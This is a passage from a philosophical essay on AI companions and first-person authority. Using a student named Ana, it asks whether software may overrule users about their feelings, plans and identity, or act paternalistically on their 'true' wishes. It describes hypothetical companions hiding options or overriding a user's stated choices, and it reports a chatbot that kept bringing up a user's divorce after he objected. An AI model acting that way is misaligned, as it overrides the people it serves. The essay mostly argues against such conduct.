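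Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, would reject the exemption. He holds that people make gross mistakes even about their current experience, and even when they have time to reflect on it. In his example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger, finds none and tells her so. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions and that she reads his face better than he introspects. The story illustrates his claim but is weak evidence for it, because nobody independently checked whether he was angry, and we accept that his wife was right only because he later agrees with her.

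Schwitzgebel has stronger evidence about vision. Most people believe they see a wide stretch of their desk sharply at any moment, and are astonished at how close to the centre of their view a playing card must be before they can name it. He concedes that the card test by itself measures eyesight, not experience. The result applies to feelings only by analogy.

None of this makes the companion a better judge of Ana's feelings than she is. The first premise is comparative, so Ana could be a mediocre judge and still be the best one available. Schwitzgebel's wife knew him well and could see his face, while a companion that works through text has to rely on the time of a message, its punctuation and stored records.

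### How accurately machines read people

Machines do fairly well on some tests of identifying emotions, which makes the philosophical question more pressing. *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* (Kim, 2026) summarises a study by Inoshita, Zhou, Kawai and Yada that compared four large language models, and a smaller model trained for the task, on two collections of text that people had labelled for emotion. Across 640,000 responses, the large language models came close to the human labels but did not reproduce the pattern of human uncertainty, especially for emotions that depend on context or on what a writer implies.

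In studies of this kind, the answer key comes from annotators who read the text but don't know the writer. A model that agrees with them reads as a typical reader does. If Ana writes "fine, whatever" and most annotators choose "annoyed", a model that also chooses "annoyed" is marked correct, even if she felt nothing in particular and kept it short because she was typing with one hand. This result can't show that the model knows her feelings better than she does, because nobody asked her what she felt.

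*Robust to Which Measure?* reports that conclusions about emotion drawn from 351,734 narratives did not fully hold when the measure changed. Adding a camera might not help much in identifying emotions. A large review by Barrett and colleagues, cited in Inoshita's *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026), found that facial movements do not correspond one-to-one with emotions.

A model's guesses about traits and intentions are hard to score. If researchers test its guesses about personality against people's answers to a questionnaire, the model can at best predict what people say about themselves. That makes self-report the standard and gives no ground for overruling it. Guesses about intentions can be tested more independently, against what people go on to do. But even if Ana is still enrolled in October, she may have intended to leave in June and then changed her mind, perhaps partly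 because of the companion.

A companion does have one advantage over its user in that it keeps records. Suppose Ana has written about quitting before each of her last three exams and has forgotten two of those evenings. The software can find the pattern by searching her messages, without any insight into her character. As records lengthen and models improve, the claim that people know themselves best may well become false for some people on some questions. If interpretive authority rested on knowledge alone, the machine would then have it on those questions. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think that Ana's authority rests at least partly on something else.

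### Making up one's mind

When Ana says that she is leaving in July, she isn't reporting something she has observed about herself. She has thought about medicine, music and money and come to a decision. The philosopher Richard Moran builds his account of first-person authority on this difference. In outline:

1. People ordinarily answer "Do I intend to leave?" by considering whether to leave, just as they answer "Do I believe it will rain?" by considering the weather.
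2. Answering in this way is making up one's mind, so it partly settles what one intends or believes.
3. Other people can offer reasons, but they can't make up someone's mind for her. Beyond that, they can only describe or predict.
4. So an outsider's prediction, however accurate, does not settle what she intends or believes.

Moran separates this kind of authority from accuracy with a thought experiment, which the philosopher Jane Heal describes. A woman reports her own states of mind correctly because, without noticing it, she diagnoses herself as a superb psychoanalyst would. She might say that she resents her brother in the same way she would say that a neighbour resents his, and be right without endorsing the resentment. Her reports would be reliable but would lack something that ordinary statements about oneself have. A companion with perfect accuracy would be in the same position, except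 that it would be describing someone else's mind.

Suppose the companion estimates a 90% chance that Ana will still be a medical student in the autumn. The estimate might be excellent, and Ana could take it seriously and still intend to leave, as people who have twice failed to give up smoking can intend to stop, although philosophers disagree about how far someone can intend what she expects not to do. But she can't sensibly settle whether to leave by consulting the estimate, because that would replace her decision with a forecast of her own behaviour.

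The philosopher Charles Taylor applies a similar idea to feelings. When someone comes to see that her guilt was misplaced, the guilt itself changes, so her understanding of the emotion was part of it. Kim's newsletter, profryankim, gives the example of a single sentence that could carry disappointment, relief, humiliation and held-back anger at once, when the speaker may not yet know which of them will become central. If Ana's feelings about leaving are like that, there is not yet a settled fact about them that a better instrument could detect.

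The argument has limits. Moran himself points out that a person's view of herself can make some descriptions of her true but not others. If Ana takes herself to be torn, then to that extent she is torn, but she doesn't become wholehearted by calling herself wholehearted, or rested by saying she isn't tired. Critics also object that Moran makes the mind too intellectual, since people feel and want many things they have never deliberated about. A commitment can also be hollow. If Ana announced her departure every June and re-enrolled every September, her companion still couldn't decide for her, but it could reasonably ask whether this time was different.

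### Overruling someone about who they are

The ethical argument comes mainly from work on gender. Talia Mae Bettcher, a philosopher, argues in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) that trans politics should start from the principle that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. On her view, others should accept a person's claim about their gender as part of respecting them as an autonomous agent. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, builds on Bettcher and spells out why disbelief does wrong. In a form that isn't tied to gender, the reasoning goes:

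1. People take on some identities for personal or political reasons, and use them to make sense of what they do.
2. To show that such a claim has failed, an outsider would need to know how the person understands the identity and how it fits the whole pattern of her conduct.
3. Outsiders hardly ever know this, and demanding it usually invades her privacy.
4. To presume to judge anyway is to treat her as less competent than oneself to remember, interpret and direct her own life.
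5. So overruling her nearly always wrongs her, even when some of the evidence points the other way.

Woollard illustrates the second premise with a woman who, asked why she loves her partner, might answer that he does the dishes every night. A hostile questioner could conclude that she values him only as household help. He would miss that the dishes stand for her partner's commitment to an equal relationship, along with everything else she couldn't put into words on the spot. A companion would make the same mistake if it asked Ana what makes her a musician and marked her down for saying that she likes writing choruses.

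Woollard does not treat this authority as absolute, and her difficult cases include people who claim a gender to mock trans people. The critical essay *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* goes further and argues that an unqualified duty not to reject someone's self-identification is too strong to be plausible. It proposes a weaker right to recognition, which people have when they can satisfactorily defend their self-identification against challenges. That may work between people who owe each other explanations. With a companion, Ana would have to defend her identity to software, and the software's provider would decide what counts as satisfactory.

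Woollard also discusses an example from Gus Turyn that bears on stored records. Dana misgenders Chris, who is nonbinary, early in a conversation, and Chris corrects her. She uses the right pronouns for the rest of the evening but privately believes that Chris is really a man. Turyn thinks this belief would wrong Chris even if Dana had behaved faultlessly throughout. A companion could do something similar by telling Ana that of course she's a musician while keeping an inferred record that calls music a phase. It is doubtful that software can wrong anyone by what it "believes". But Dana keeps her opinion to herself, whereas the software may retrieve the record and use it in the next reply, so the companion's behaviour probably won't stay faultless for long.

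How far the argument extends beyond gender depends on the identity. Bettcher describes a practice, shared by some trans communities, in which a person who says "I'm a woman" is taking on a category rather than reporting a fact about the body. People who reject the whole practice disagree with her about the practice itself, not just about one person's claim. Bettcher's other example of an identity that people take on is being a philosopher, and being a musician seems similar. Being a doctor is different because universities and licensing bodies decide who is one, so Ana can't become a doctor by saying she is.

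### Why feelings are the least secure

Applied to what Ana wrote, the three arguments give uneven protection.

| What Ana says | She knows best | She is making up her mind | Overruling her wrongs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not upset" | Probably, though people do make mistakes about this | Only in part: it can shape mixed feelings but not tiredness or panic | Sometimes: it can be belittling, but people also correct each other about moods all the time |
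| "I'm leaving in July" | Yes about the plan, less so about its causes or whether she will carry it out | Yes, and this is where the argument is strongest | Yes, because the decision belongs to her |
| "I'm a musician, really" | Usually, since outsiders see little of the evidence | Yes for identities that people take on, no for those that institutions confer | Yes, and this is where the argument is strongest |

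An accurate machine would therefore threaten Ana's authority over her feelings most. Her authority over her intentions and identity has other grounds, but when she says she isn't upset, her authority depends largely on her being the better judge. One could accept this and let the companion overrule her about her moods once it is good enough. Inoshita instead tries to find a reason why no machine could ever be good enough.

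### Inoshita's argument from the limits of measurement

Inoshita starts from how people build and test emotion-recognition systems. Annotators read a text and choose a label for it under fixed instructions. For measurement, he defines the meaning of the emotion as the distribution of labels that annotators from some population would give, and he calls this the meaning distribution. For a text x and a label c, θ_c(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give x that label.

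In his example, five annotators label a text. Two choose "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral", so the observed proportions are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One of his measures of spread, the Gini–Simpson index, is 1 minus the sum of the squared proportions, or 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64. If these were the true proportions, two randomly drawn annotators would disagree 64% of the time, and even the best single label would match only 40% of annotators.

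Inoshita splits the uncertainty into two parts. One part comes from asking only five people, and more annotators would remove it. The other, which he calls irreducible, is disagreement that would remain however many people were asked. Small samples also understate disagreement. A single annotator shows none, and if the true level were 0.64, groups of five would show only about 0.51 on average. Inoshita proves the general point with Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

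A model can still attach high confidence to a single label. At best, that confidence measures how reliably the model predicts the label annotators favour, not whether they were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. Kim gives the example of a display reading "sadness: 0.94", which appears to identify someone's emotion but shows only which category the model ranks highest. Inoshita has not yet measured how often high confidence and deep disagreement coincide in real data.

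This argument about measurement doesn't establish who should have the last word. Inoshita therefore adds an explicit normative premise that if a system cannot in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as authoritative about that quantity. He compares such a system to a scale marked in grams, which can't settle a difference of half a gram. He assigns the remaining authority to the person who has the emotion, because she has privileged access to the context and history that give it meaning, and because false readings from outside can distort how she understands herself.

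The argument is careful, but there are at least three problems with it.

The first step may not support the premise, which applies to quantities that a system cannot recover *in principle*. Five annotators are too few to estimate a distribution over more than twenty labels, but that is a practical limit. With thousands of annotators, one could estimate the distribution as closely as one liked. The annotators would still disagree, but a system could report their disagreement, for example as 40% confused, 40% disappointed and 20% neutral. Inoshita has shown that no single label captures a divided distribution. That is a good reason to distrust single labels, but it doesn't show that there is anything a system can never recover.

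The distribution also records only how readers would label Ana's message, and she may differ from all of them. If every annotator called her June message sad, the irreducible part would be zero, but she might still be feeling mostly relief. Readers might also split evenly over a message whose author had no doubts. Kim similarly warns against confusing the annotators' distribution with the whole of what a person lives through.

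This causes trouble when disagreement is low, because Inoshita allows a system limited authority in such cases. Kim's framework defends affective sovereignty (the claim that people should remain the final interpreters of their own emotions) as a matter of design and not of measurement. Kim objects that a person's standing shouldn't depend on whether some residue exceeds a threshold. The objection seems right, because someone putting on a brave face may write a message that every reader calls cheerful. A system with authority over clear cases would then have authority over this one, even though only the writer could correct the mistake.

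The normative premise is also open to doubt, because people often give authority to judges who can't establish the fact in question. A football referee may have no way of knowing whether a defender meant to handle the ball, but his decision stands because the players need a decision and agreed to accept his. One could reply that Ana never agreed to let her companion decide what she feels. But then the objection rests on her lack of consent and no longer on the limits of measurement.

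Disqualifying the instrument also doesn't settle who should decide instead. If my kitchen scale can't detect half a gram, it doesn't follow that I can. Inoshita argues that Ana has authority because she brings the context together and takes responsibility for what she makes of it, not because she measures more finely, and he cites Moran in support. His answer therefore depends on the argument from making up one's mind, which has a known weakness about moods and sensations. His preprint gives a sound reason not to mistake confidence for insight, but the case for Ana's authority over her feelings still rests mostly on the older arguments.

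### When someone else has the better words

Outside readings of a person are often helpful, though so far they have appeared mainly as a threat. People deceive themselves about their drinking, their marriages and how much things bother them, and a friend who points this out may help them greatly. Some people also lack the words for what is happening to them, through no fault of their own.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this "hermeneutical injustice". It happens when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to make sense of an important part of their experience or explain it to others. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly harassed her. With no accepted name for what had happened, she gave "personal reasons" for leaving when she applied for unemployment benefit, and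 lost her claim. Women who took up her case compared similar experiences and chose the term "sexual harassment".

This is a serious objection to first-person authority if having the last word means that nobody else should speak. Wood's own first account was inadequate, and if others had simply deferred to it, she would have been left with "personal reasons" as her explanation. Similarly, Ana might describe herself as lazy when a supervisor has been humiliating her every week. A companion that has kept her accounts of those weeks, and that runs on a model trained on thousands of similar stories, might be the first to suggest a different description. Leaving "lazy" unchallenged out of respect for her authority would not help her.

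The example doesn't support overruling people, though. The new term helped because women could compare it with their own experience and recognise what had happened to them. If an official had only entered it in a file without telling anyone, Wood would have understood no more than before. Similarly, if Ana is fooling herself about her mood, telling her may help her see it, but silently acting on the diagnosis won't.

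A companion may also supply the wrong words. A model learns from what people have already written, so it probably lacks many of the concepts they lack, and it can apply a familiar label where a new concept is needed. Woollard, following Bettcher, notes that people unfamiliar with trans communities may lack the cultural knowledge to interpret what they see there. A user with an unusual experience may therefore get a fluent, confident and conventional interpretation of it just when she was about to find a better one.

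The sensible course is to let a companion offer readings and to stop it from imposing them. Compare two replies to Ana's "I'm not upset":

- "You wrote about quitting before each of your last three exams. Do you think that has anything to do with this?"
- "You're exhausted, and you don't really mean this."

The question gives Ana the evidence and lets her draw the conclusion. She can check the dates, say no, or recognise some truth in the suggestion. The flat statement gives her nothing to check and makes her denial look like a further symptom. But polite wording isn't enough to make an interpretation an offer. If she says no and the companion still treats her as distressed, it has overridden her by acting on its own reading instead of the one she stated. If it stores the reading without mentioning it, she can't say no.

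Imposition can also happen gradually. Kim argues in *Interpretive Authority* that the threshold comes when the practical conditions for disagreement start to disappear, and that a system can become hard to refuse without forcing anything, because other interpretations become less available. A companion that asks Ana a question once is offering her an interpretation, but if it asks every night for a month, it may start to change how she sees herself, even though it is still only asking.

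When Ana rejects the companion's interpretation, its response should depend on whether she was talking about what she feels, intends or is. If she denies being upset, it can drop that conclusion but keep the observation that she wrote about quitting before three exams, which is true whatever she feels. If she says she is leaving in July, it can still tell her, if she asks, that it has doubts about whether she will, because a forecast doesn't contradict an intention. If she says she is a musician, it has little standing to argue, though it can discuss whether she'll be able to pay the rent.

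The companion may need to be most careful when Ana doesn't contradict it. Asked how she feels about leaving, she might write "I don't know." A rule against overriding her own reading wouldn't protect her here, because she doesn't have one yet. If Taylor is right, she may still be working out what the feeling is, and a confident suggestion could decide that for her. The companion could offer two or three possibilities and ask whether any of them fits, or it could wait.

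## Acting on what a person would want on reflection

A companion that followed only Ana's literal words would sometimes serve her badly. She might ask it to book the cheapest flight to an audition, forgetting that the fare doesn't cover her keyboard. She might say at dinner that she must be asleep by midnight, then ask for another episode at one in the morning. Going a little beyond what she says can seem respectful in these cases, because it serves her own aim.

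### The case for seeing further

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) retells a story about two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that she says goodbye and steps onto the downtown one. Her friend grabs her hand and drags her off. She is annoyed until her friend explains.

The argument behind the story goes roughly like this.

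1. What people say or do at a given moment can miss what they are really after, because they lack a fact, aren't paying attention, or have a strong desire that conflicts with something they care about more.
2. Other people can sometimes see the gap.
3. Someone who acts on the deeper aim serves the person's own values and doesn't impose foreign ones.
4. People often recognise this afterwards and are grateful.
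5. So acting on what a person would want on reflection can respect her more than following her words.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and a companion with months of records may be quite good at spotting some gaps. Gratitude is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervention helped make the person who gives thanks. Without it, Ana might have become a musician and been just as glad, but we seldom hear about that alternative. The third premise is the hardest to defend because it assumes that we can say what Ana's deeper aim is and that someone else can find it out.

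### A better-informed adviser

Philosophers have tried to define such aims as idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were better informed and reasoning well. Peter Railton gave one of the best-known versions in 1986. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his three-step construction.

1. Take the actual person, A. Here that is Ana in June.
2. Imagine A+, who is Ana with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and no flaws in how she reasons from ends to means.
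3. Ask A+ what she would want A to want, if she were in A's actual position.

Without the third step, the theory gives silly results. A+ already knows everything about the music business, so she has no wish to read a guide to it, but Ana may still have reason to read one. A+ has to advise the actual Ana, who has gaps in her knowledge, debts and an exam on Friday.

Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She notes that they offer a standard for comparing very different lives, even if people can't use it when they choose. The distinction between a standard and a way of choosing matters for a companion. Railton's theory is about what is good for Ana, and it doesn't follow that a friend, or a program with a guess about A+, may act on that guess. Someone could accept the theory and still think that Ana should decide.

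In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, distinguished a person's decision from their "volition". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and giving him an empty box would not help him. Yudkowsky's larger proposal concerned the combined wishes of humanity, but the case of a single person is enough to show the idea's appeal and its difficulty.

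The idea is attractive because the example changes so little about Fred. He learns one fact, and he would accept the correction at once. The full definition goes much further. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For Ana, the last clause alone raises the question she is trying to answer, since she may wish to be a doctor on some days and a musician on others. The example also leaves out the obvious option of telling Fred that the diamond is in box B.

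### "Leaving medicine isn't you"

Suppose Ana's companion answers her June message with "Leaving medicine isn't you." The companion is claiming that Ana herself cares more about medicine than about music and has lost sight of it, not that medicine is the better career.

Ben-Moshe's distinction between internal and external paternalism combines two questions that can have different answers: whether the standard by which Ana is mistaken comes from her own values, and whether she could come to accept it by thinking it over.

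| | She could accept the standard after thinking | She could not |
|---|---|---|
| **It comes from her own values** | The companion slows her down because she has long wanted to treat patients, and a week's thought would remind her of it | It insists that deep down she wants medicine, though no reasoning would ever bring her to agree |
| **It comes from elsewhere** | It ranks doctors above musicians because they are more useful, and a good argument might convince her | It treats dropping out as shameful, which she will never accept |

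Paternalism is easiest to justify in the top left cell, where it is internal on both counts. Ben-Moshe's main example is Mr. R., who falls from a horse and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks for the ventilator to be disconnected. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his condition. An intern thinks that the trauma has distorted his identity and that the doctors should refuse his request. If they refuse, they override him by a standard that is arguably his own. By contrast, a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken applies an outside standard.

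Evidence about someone's "true self", in Ben-Moshe's sense of their strongest and most central values, usually comes from their past. Ana's January request for help with finishing a degree looks like evidence of this sort, but it is weaker than Mr. R.'s statement to his wife, because he had considered the situation he later found himself in. As far as the record shows, Ana never said what she would want if she came to prefer something else. Evidence about an "ideal self" concerns what a person might come to value after imagining her options properly or sorting out a contradiction. If Ana says that nothing matters more than music and also that nothing matters more than becoming a surgeon, she has a contradiction to work out, but it doesn't show which way she will resolve it.

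Telling Ana "this isn't you" once, openly, barely interferes with her. The companion becomes paternalistic if it then withholds the withdrawal form or the list of music courses. Ben-Moshe argues that anyone who sincerely believes a person could come to agree will avoid damaging her ability to think, and will eventually concede. If Mr. R. talks his situation through over a long period and still prefers to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values. Insisting further would be a mistake or "mere bluff". A companion would also be mistaken or bluffing if it still told Ana in August that leaving wasn't her, after weeks of conversation in which she never wavered.

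Ben-Moshe seems too permissive for this setting when he suggests, in a footnote, that hiding some opportunities from a person need not undermine her ability to deliberate. Ana deliberates partly by looking at what is available, so a companion that hid the music courses would interfere with the thinking that is supposed to bring her back to medicine. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim to have justified internal paternalism, and he allows that its risks may outweigh its benefits. He says doctors who practise it should know the patient well, or rely on someone who does, keep deliberating with the patient, and be wary of imposing their own values. A companion can certainly keep talking with Ana, but it is less clear whether it knows her well, since it knows only what she has typed.

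### When paternalism counts as assistance

London and Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, ask what it takes for an AI system to assist someone, and conclude that paternalism counts as assistance in a few cases.

Their account separates a person's considered values, which they write as *v*, from passing preferences, *u*. Choosing between two pencils by *u* is harmless. Making a momentous choice by a *u* that conflicts with *v* is a breakdown of agency. They don't assume that *v* puts a life on a single scale. It gives a list of scores, one for each of the person's goals. One life beats another only if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. If *Q* is the set of lives open to her, those that nothing beats are

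M(Q, v) = { b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) ≻ v(b) }

where ≻ means "beats" in this sense. Suppose Ana has two goals, a secure income and making music, and that these are her options with invented scores out of ten:

- finish medicine and play at weekends: (8, 4)
- leave in July for a music course: (3, 9)
- leave in July with no plan: (2, 7)

The music course beats having no plan on both goals. Neither medicine nor the music course beats the other, so both belong to M. London and Heidari hold that the choice within M belongs to the person. They also hold that an interaction is permissible only if, for every life in M, it leaves her an option at least as good by her own values. A companion that warned her against leaving without a plan would meet this condition, but one that made her miss the course deadline would break it, because none of her remaining options would score a 9 for music.

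So even a companion that knew Ana's considered values perfectly might have no basis for choosing medicine over music for her. The scores are crude, and London and Heidari say the same about their own numerical example. They don't intend developers to use the model as an automatic test of whether a system complies.

They then set out when paternalism is justified. All four conditions must hold:

1. the helper knows what the person would choose if she could make an informed, considered choice by her own values;
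2. she is ignorant of some fact that would lead her to choose differently;
3. it isn't possible in the circumstances to tell her;
4. the burden on her doesn't outweigh the risk of her missing out.

The friend on the platform meets all four. She would fail the last one if she stopped the whole train or injured her friend.

Ana's companion would usually fail the third condition. It is talking with her, so it can tell her about any readmission rule she doesn't know. It is also unlikely to meet the first, because what she would choose by her own values is the very question she faces in June. The conditions fit small, urgent errors of fact far better than changes of career.

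London and Heidari say that justified cases are "likely relatively rare", and they warn against taking their argument as a case for designing paternalistic systems. Restricting someone's agency is a moral problem in itself, and the helper's estimate of that person's values is likely to be poorly calibrated, so mistakes will be common. In most of their acceptable examples, users set the restriction themselves, against behaviour they can foresee, and it is limited in time and scope. Someone who expects to get drunk installs software that blocks email until they solve some maths problems, and an older person has a system disconnect scam calls. Ana also made her January request herself, but she gave no end date and named no particular behaviour to prevent. The account also treats a person's considered values as fixed, while Ana's may be changing.

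### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* describes how this way of thinking can become politically dangerous. People speak of mastering themselves, so they picture a higher self that rules and a lower self that obeys, and they come to see the higher self as the "real" one. Somebody else can then claim to speak for that real self, and ignore or bully the actual person while maintaining that he is only giving her what she truly wants.

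Berlin accepts that others may know better than a person what is good for her, and that coercing her for her own good may at times benefit her and even widen her liberty. He doesn't say such coercion is always wrong, but he objects to the further claim that she has therefore chosen it herself. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what she would choose if she were different as what she chooses now. It also removes the need to justify the coercion, since she has supposedly agreed to it.

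The distinction applies to the companion's wording. "I think you'd regret leaving" is a claim about what would be good for Ana, and she can dispute it. "You don't really want to leave" attributes to her a wish she hasn't expressed. If the companion then treats her protests as coming from a lower, tired self, nothing she says can count against the companion's claim.

Ben-Moshe has a fair reply to Berlin. He holds that internal paternalism is still paternalism, because it limits a person's liberty or interferes with her decisions. He therefore doesn't claim that Mr. R. has agreed to anything. He also requires that the person could come to accept the standard, which gives her protests some weight as evidence. Moreover, a chat program can't torture anyone. These points answer Berlin in theory, but they are less reassuring about a product, because its users would have to rely on the provider to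 observe the distinction in every reply.

The danger is less obvious when the user welcomes it. In a 1962 television interview, reprinted on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page for *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin described people who want above all to be governed by those who understand them. Such a person, he said, might conclude, "I don't mind how much of my life is pried into". He was talking about states, but a user who feels that her companion knows her better than anyone may likewise accept prying and control in return for being understood.

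### Which ideal Ana?

Another problem, which does not depend on accepting Berlin's politics, is that one person can be idealised in many ways. Murphy (1999) compares three of the classic theories. Henry Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. Of the three, only Railton asks what the idealised person would want her actual self to want. According to Loeb (1995), Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a thorough criticism by facts and logic.

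These procedures could lead to different advice for Ana, so whoever chooses between them partly chooses the answer. If she learned the established facts about musicians' incomes, she might stay in medicine. If she could also vividly imagine what thirty years of each life would be like, she might leave. And a desire to be a doctor that began as a wish to please her parents might or might not survive Brandt's treatment.

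The more a person is idealised, the less the idealised version resembles them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a modern computer scientist who is curious about the long-run behaviour of a mathematical game. If enough knowledge would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the scientist, it isn't obvious why he should take the scientist's wishes as his own. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) raises the related worry that Railton's account will struggle both to make a person's good a matter of natural fact and to explain why that good has a claim on her.

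The best reply is to use idealisation only where the different procedures give the same answer. Every reasonable version of Ana would want to know that the university doesn't guarantee readmission, and every version of Fred wants box B. Ben-Moshe is similarly modest, idealising only to a somewhat more imaginative or coherent version of the same person. With this limit, the idea works for many everyday cases, in which the companion corrects Ana's facts or her means (weak paternalism, at most), but not for the choice between medicine and music, where the versions of her may well disagree.

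*On the limits of idealized values* argues that our hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. Ana might decide to trust the version of herself who has slept and talked to two working musicians. She would then have chosen the idealisation herself, and the companion could help her carry it out by suggesting whom to call.

### Observers find their own values

Even if Ana has a true self, other people may be bad at seeing it. *Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) reports three studies in which participants judged whether behaviour reflected a person's true self. In the first, participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second found the same tendency and showed that participants' own moral values affected their judgments, so people with different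 politics saw the true self in different behaviour. In the third, the pattern held whether a belief or a feeling lay behind the behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that people simply equate the true self with gut feelings or with reasoned convictions.

This is awkward in Ana's case, because someone who admires doctors will tend to conclude that deep down she wants to be a doctor, while someone who admires artists will tend to conclude that she wants to be a musician. Both will think they have discovered something about her. Ben-Moshe tells would-be paternalists to keep asking whether they are projecting their own values, but people who are projecting don't usually notice it.

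The studies are limited because participants judged people they knew only from short descriptions, and so could hardly avoid relying on their own values. A companion has months of Ana's messages, and a language model might have no stake in her career, but somebody or something still has to judge which of hundreds of messages show what is central to her. A model trained on human writing and then adjusted to suit human tastes may well have picked up the human habit of relying on one's own values when making that judgement.

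A provider could check whether a companion is expressing its own views by swapping the details in a student's records. In the second version, the student asks in January to be held to finishing a music degree, and in June, sounding just as tired, wants to leave for medicine. If the companion tells only the student in the original records that leaving "isn't you", it is expressing a view about careers.

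### How often relatives guess right

Medicine has long relied on guesses about what a person would want. When a patient can't decide, the "substituted judgement" standard says that a relative or other proxy should make the choice the patient would have made, given the patient's known goals and values. London and Heidari take the wide support for this standard as evidence that help should follow a person's own values. The standard also lets researchers measure how accurate the guesses are.

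People aren't very good at predicting what medical treatment someone else would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies that put hypothetical medical scenarios to patients and, separately, to their surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates predicted the patient's preference correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the matter beforehand. Most surrogates were close family, who had known the patient for far longer than anyone has used an AI companion.

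Software might do better at predicting what a person would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", a language model adapted to one individual by training it on material such as their own writing and past treatment decisions. They argued that it was technically feasible and ethically desirable, but they didn't test it, so the paper doesn't show how accurate its predictions would be. The idea is relevant to Ana because a companion's archive is the sort of material such a tool could use.

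Defenders of substituted judgement can rightly reply that 68% accuracy may be the best available when the patient is unconscious and somebody has to decide. That defence doesn't cover the companion, because Ana is awake and typing. The surrogates also had an easier task, since their guesses could be checked against what the patients actually said. Nobody can check a companion's guess about what Ana would want if she were fully informed.

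Higher accuracy would not necessarily solve the problem either, because a system that is usually right can still be mostly wrong when it contradicts people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 of every 100 students who say they want to leave would still want to after proper reflection, and that a companion judges each student correctly 80% of the time. It would spot 8 of the 10 who would change their minds, but it would also wrongly doubt 18 of the other 90. It would therefore be wrong about 18 of the 26 students it was inclined to override, or 69%. If half of the students would change their minds, that figure falls to 20%.

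### Asking before acting

A guess about what Ana would want on reflection can still be useful if the companion acts on it in a way that does little harm when the guess is wrong, such as by asking a question. "Did you know they don't guarantee a place if you want to come back?" helps her if she didn't know and takes a few seconds if she did. It also gives her some of the information the companion would otherwise only imagine her having, so she can say for herself what follows.

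Reminding Ana of her January request works nearly as well, provided the reminder is fair. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that even open persuasion can become manipulation when someone selects which facts to present. If the companion quotes that request, it should also mention the evening in April when she wrote that she was only happy at rehearsals.

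A short delay imposes on the user, but soft paternalism would allow one while she checks a fact she seems to have missed, as long as the companion tells her that it is waiting and why.

An unannounced act needs much more justification, and the conditions from the subway platform are about right for it. Say Ana has asked her companion to book the 9:40 train to her audition and has switched off her phone for an exam. The 9:40 is cancelled, and the last seats on the 9:10 are selling. The companion could book the earlier train and tell her as soon as she is back online. Her goal is clear, she doesn't know her train is cancelled, the companion can't reach her, and at worst she loses the price of a ticket. Similar reasoning could be used to cancel the audition on the grounds that she'd be happier as a doctor, but almost none of these conditions would be met.

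## Which version of a changing person should count

Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes a chatbot that kept bringing up a user's divorce. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told the chatbot about his wife and three children. After he and his wife separated, he mentioned it so that the chatbot would leave her out of a trip he was planning. When he later asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a bad day at work, it attributed that to the divorce too. He told it that he hadn't asked it to keep commenting on his divorce, but he says it "wouldn't let go of it".

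Del Rosario had replaced an outdated record with a correct one, and the correct one caused more trouble.

### Expired facts, changed goals and identities people have left behind

Sometimes a fact stops being true, as "Married, plans trips with his wife" did for Del Rosario. The same article describes a hypothetical user who mentions training for a marathon, later tears a knee ligament and never tells the chatbot, so it keeps planning meals for a runner.

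Sometimes a goal has changed. Del Rosario had also said that he wanted to lose weight, and the chatbot raised this when he asked for restaurants on a trip out of town. The information was correct, but he wasn't planning to diet on holiday.

Sometimes a record stays true after the person stops identifying with it. Mike Taylor, a technology consultant in New Jersey, once mentioned to his chatbot that he was a British expat, and it later recommended a bar for a "proper pint". He is still British, but he says he moved to America for its dive bars. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, warns that chatbots build a story about a person from such facts and repeat it back as fact, which she says can "box you in".

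These failures need different remedies. Outside evidence can show that a fact has expired, and an expiry date can remove it automatically. But the software can't set a date for when someone will stop thinking of herself as a future doctor. Only she can say whether that goal has changed, although her behavior may give a hint. In Taylor's case, the entry for his nationality is correct, but the software needs to stop treating it as the main guide to his tastes.

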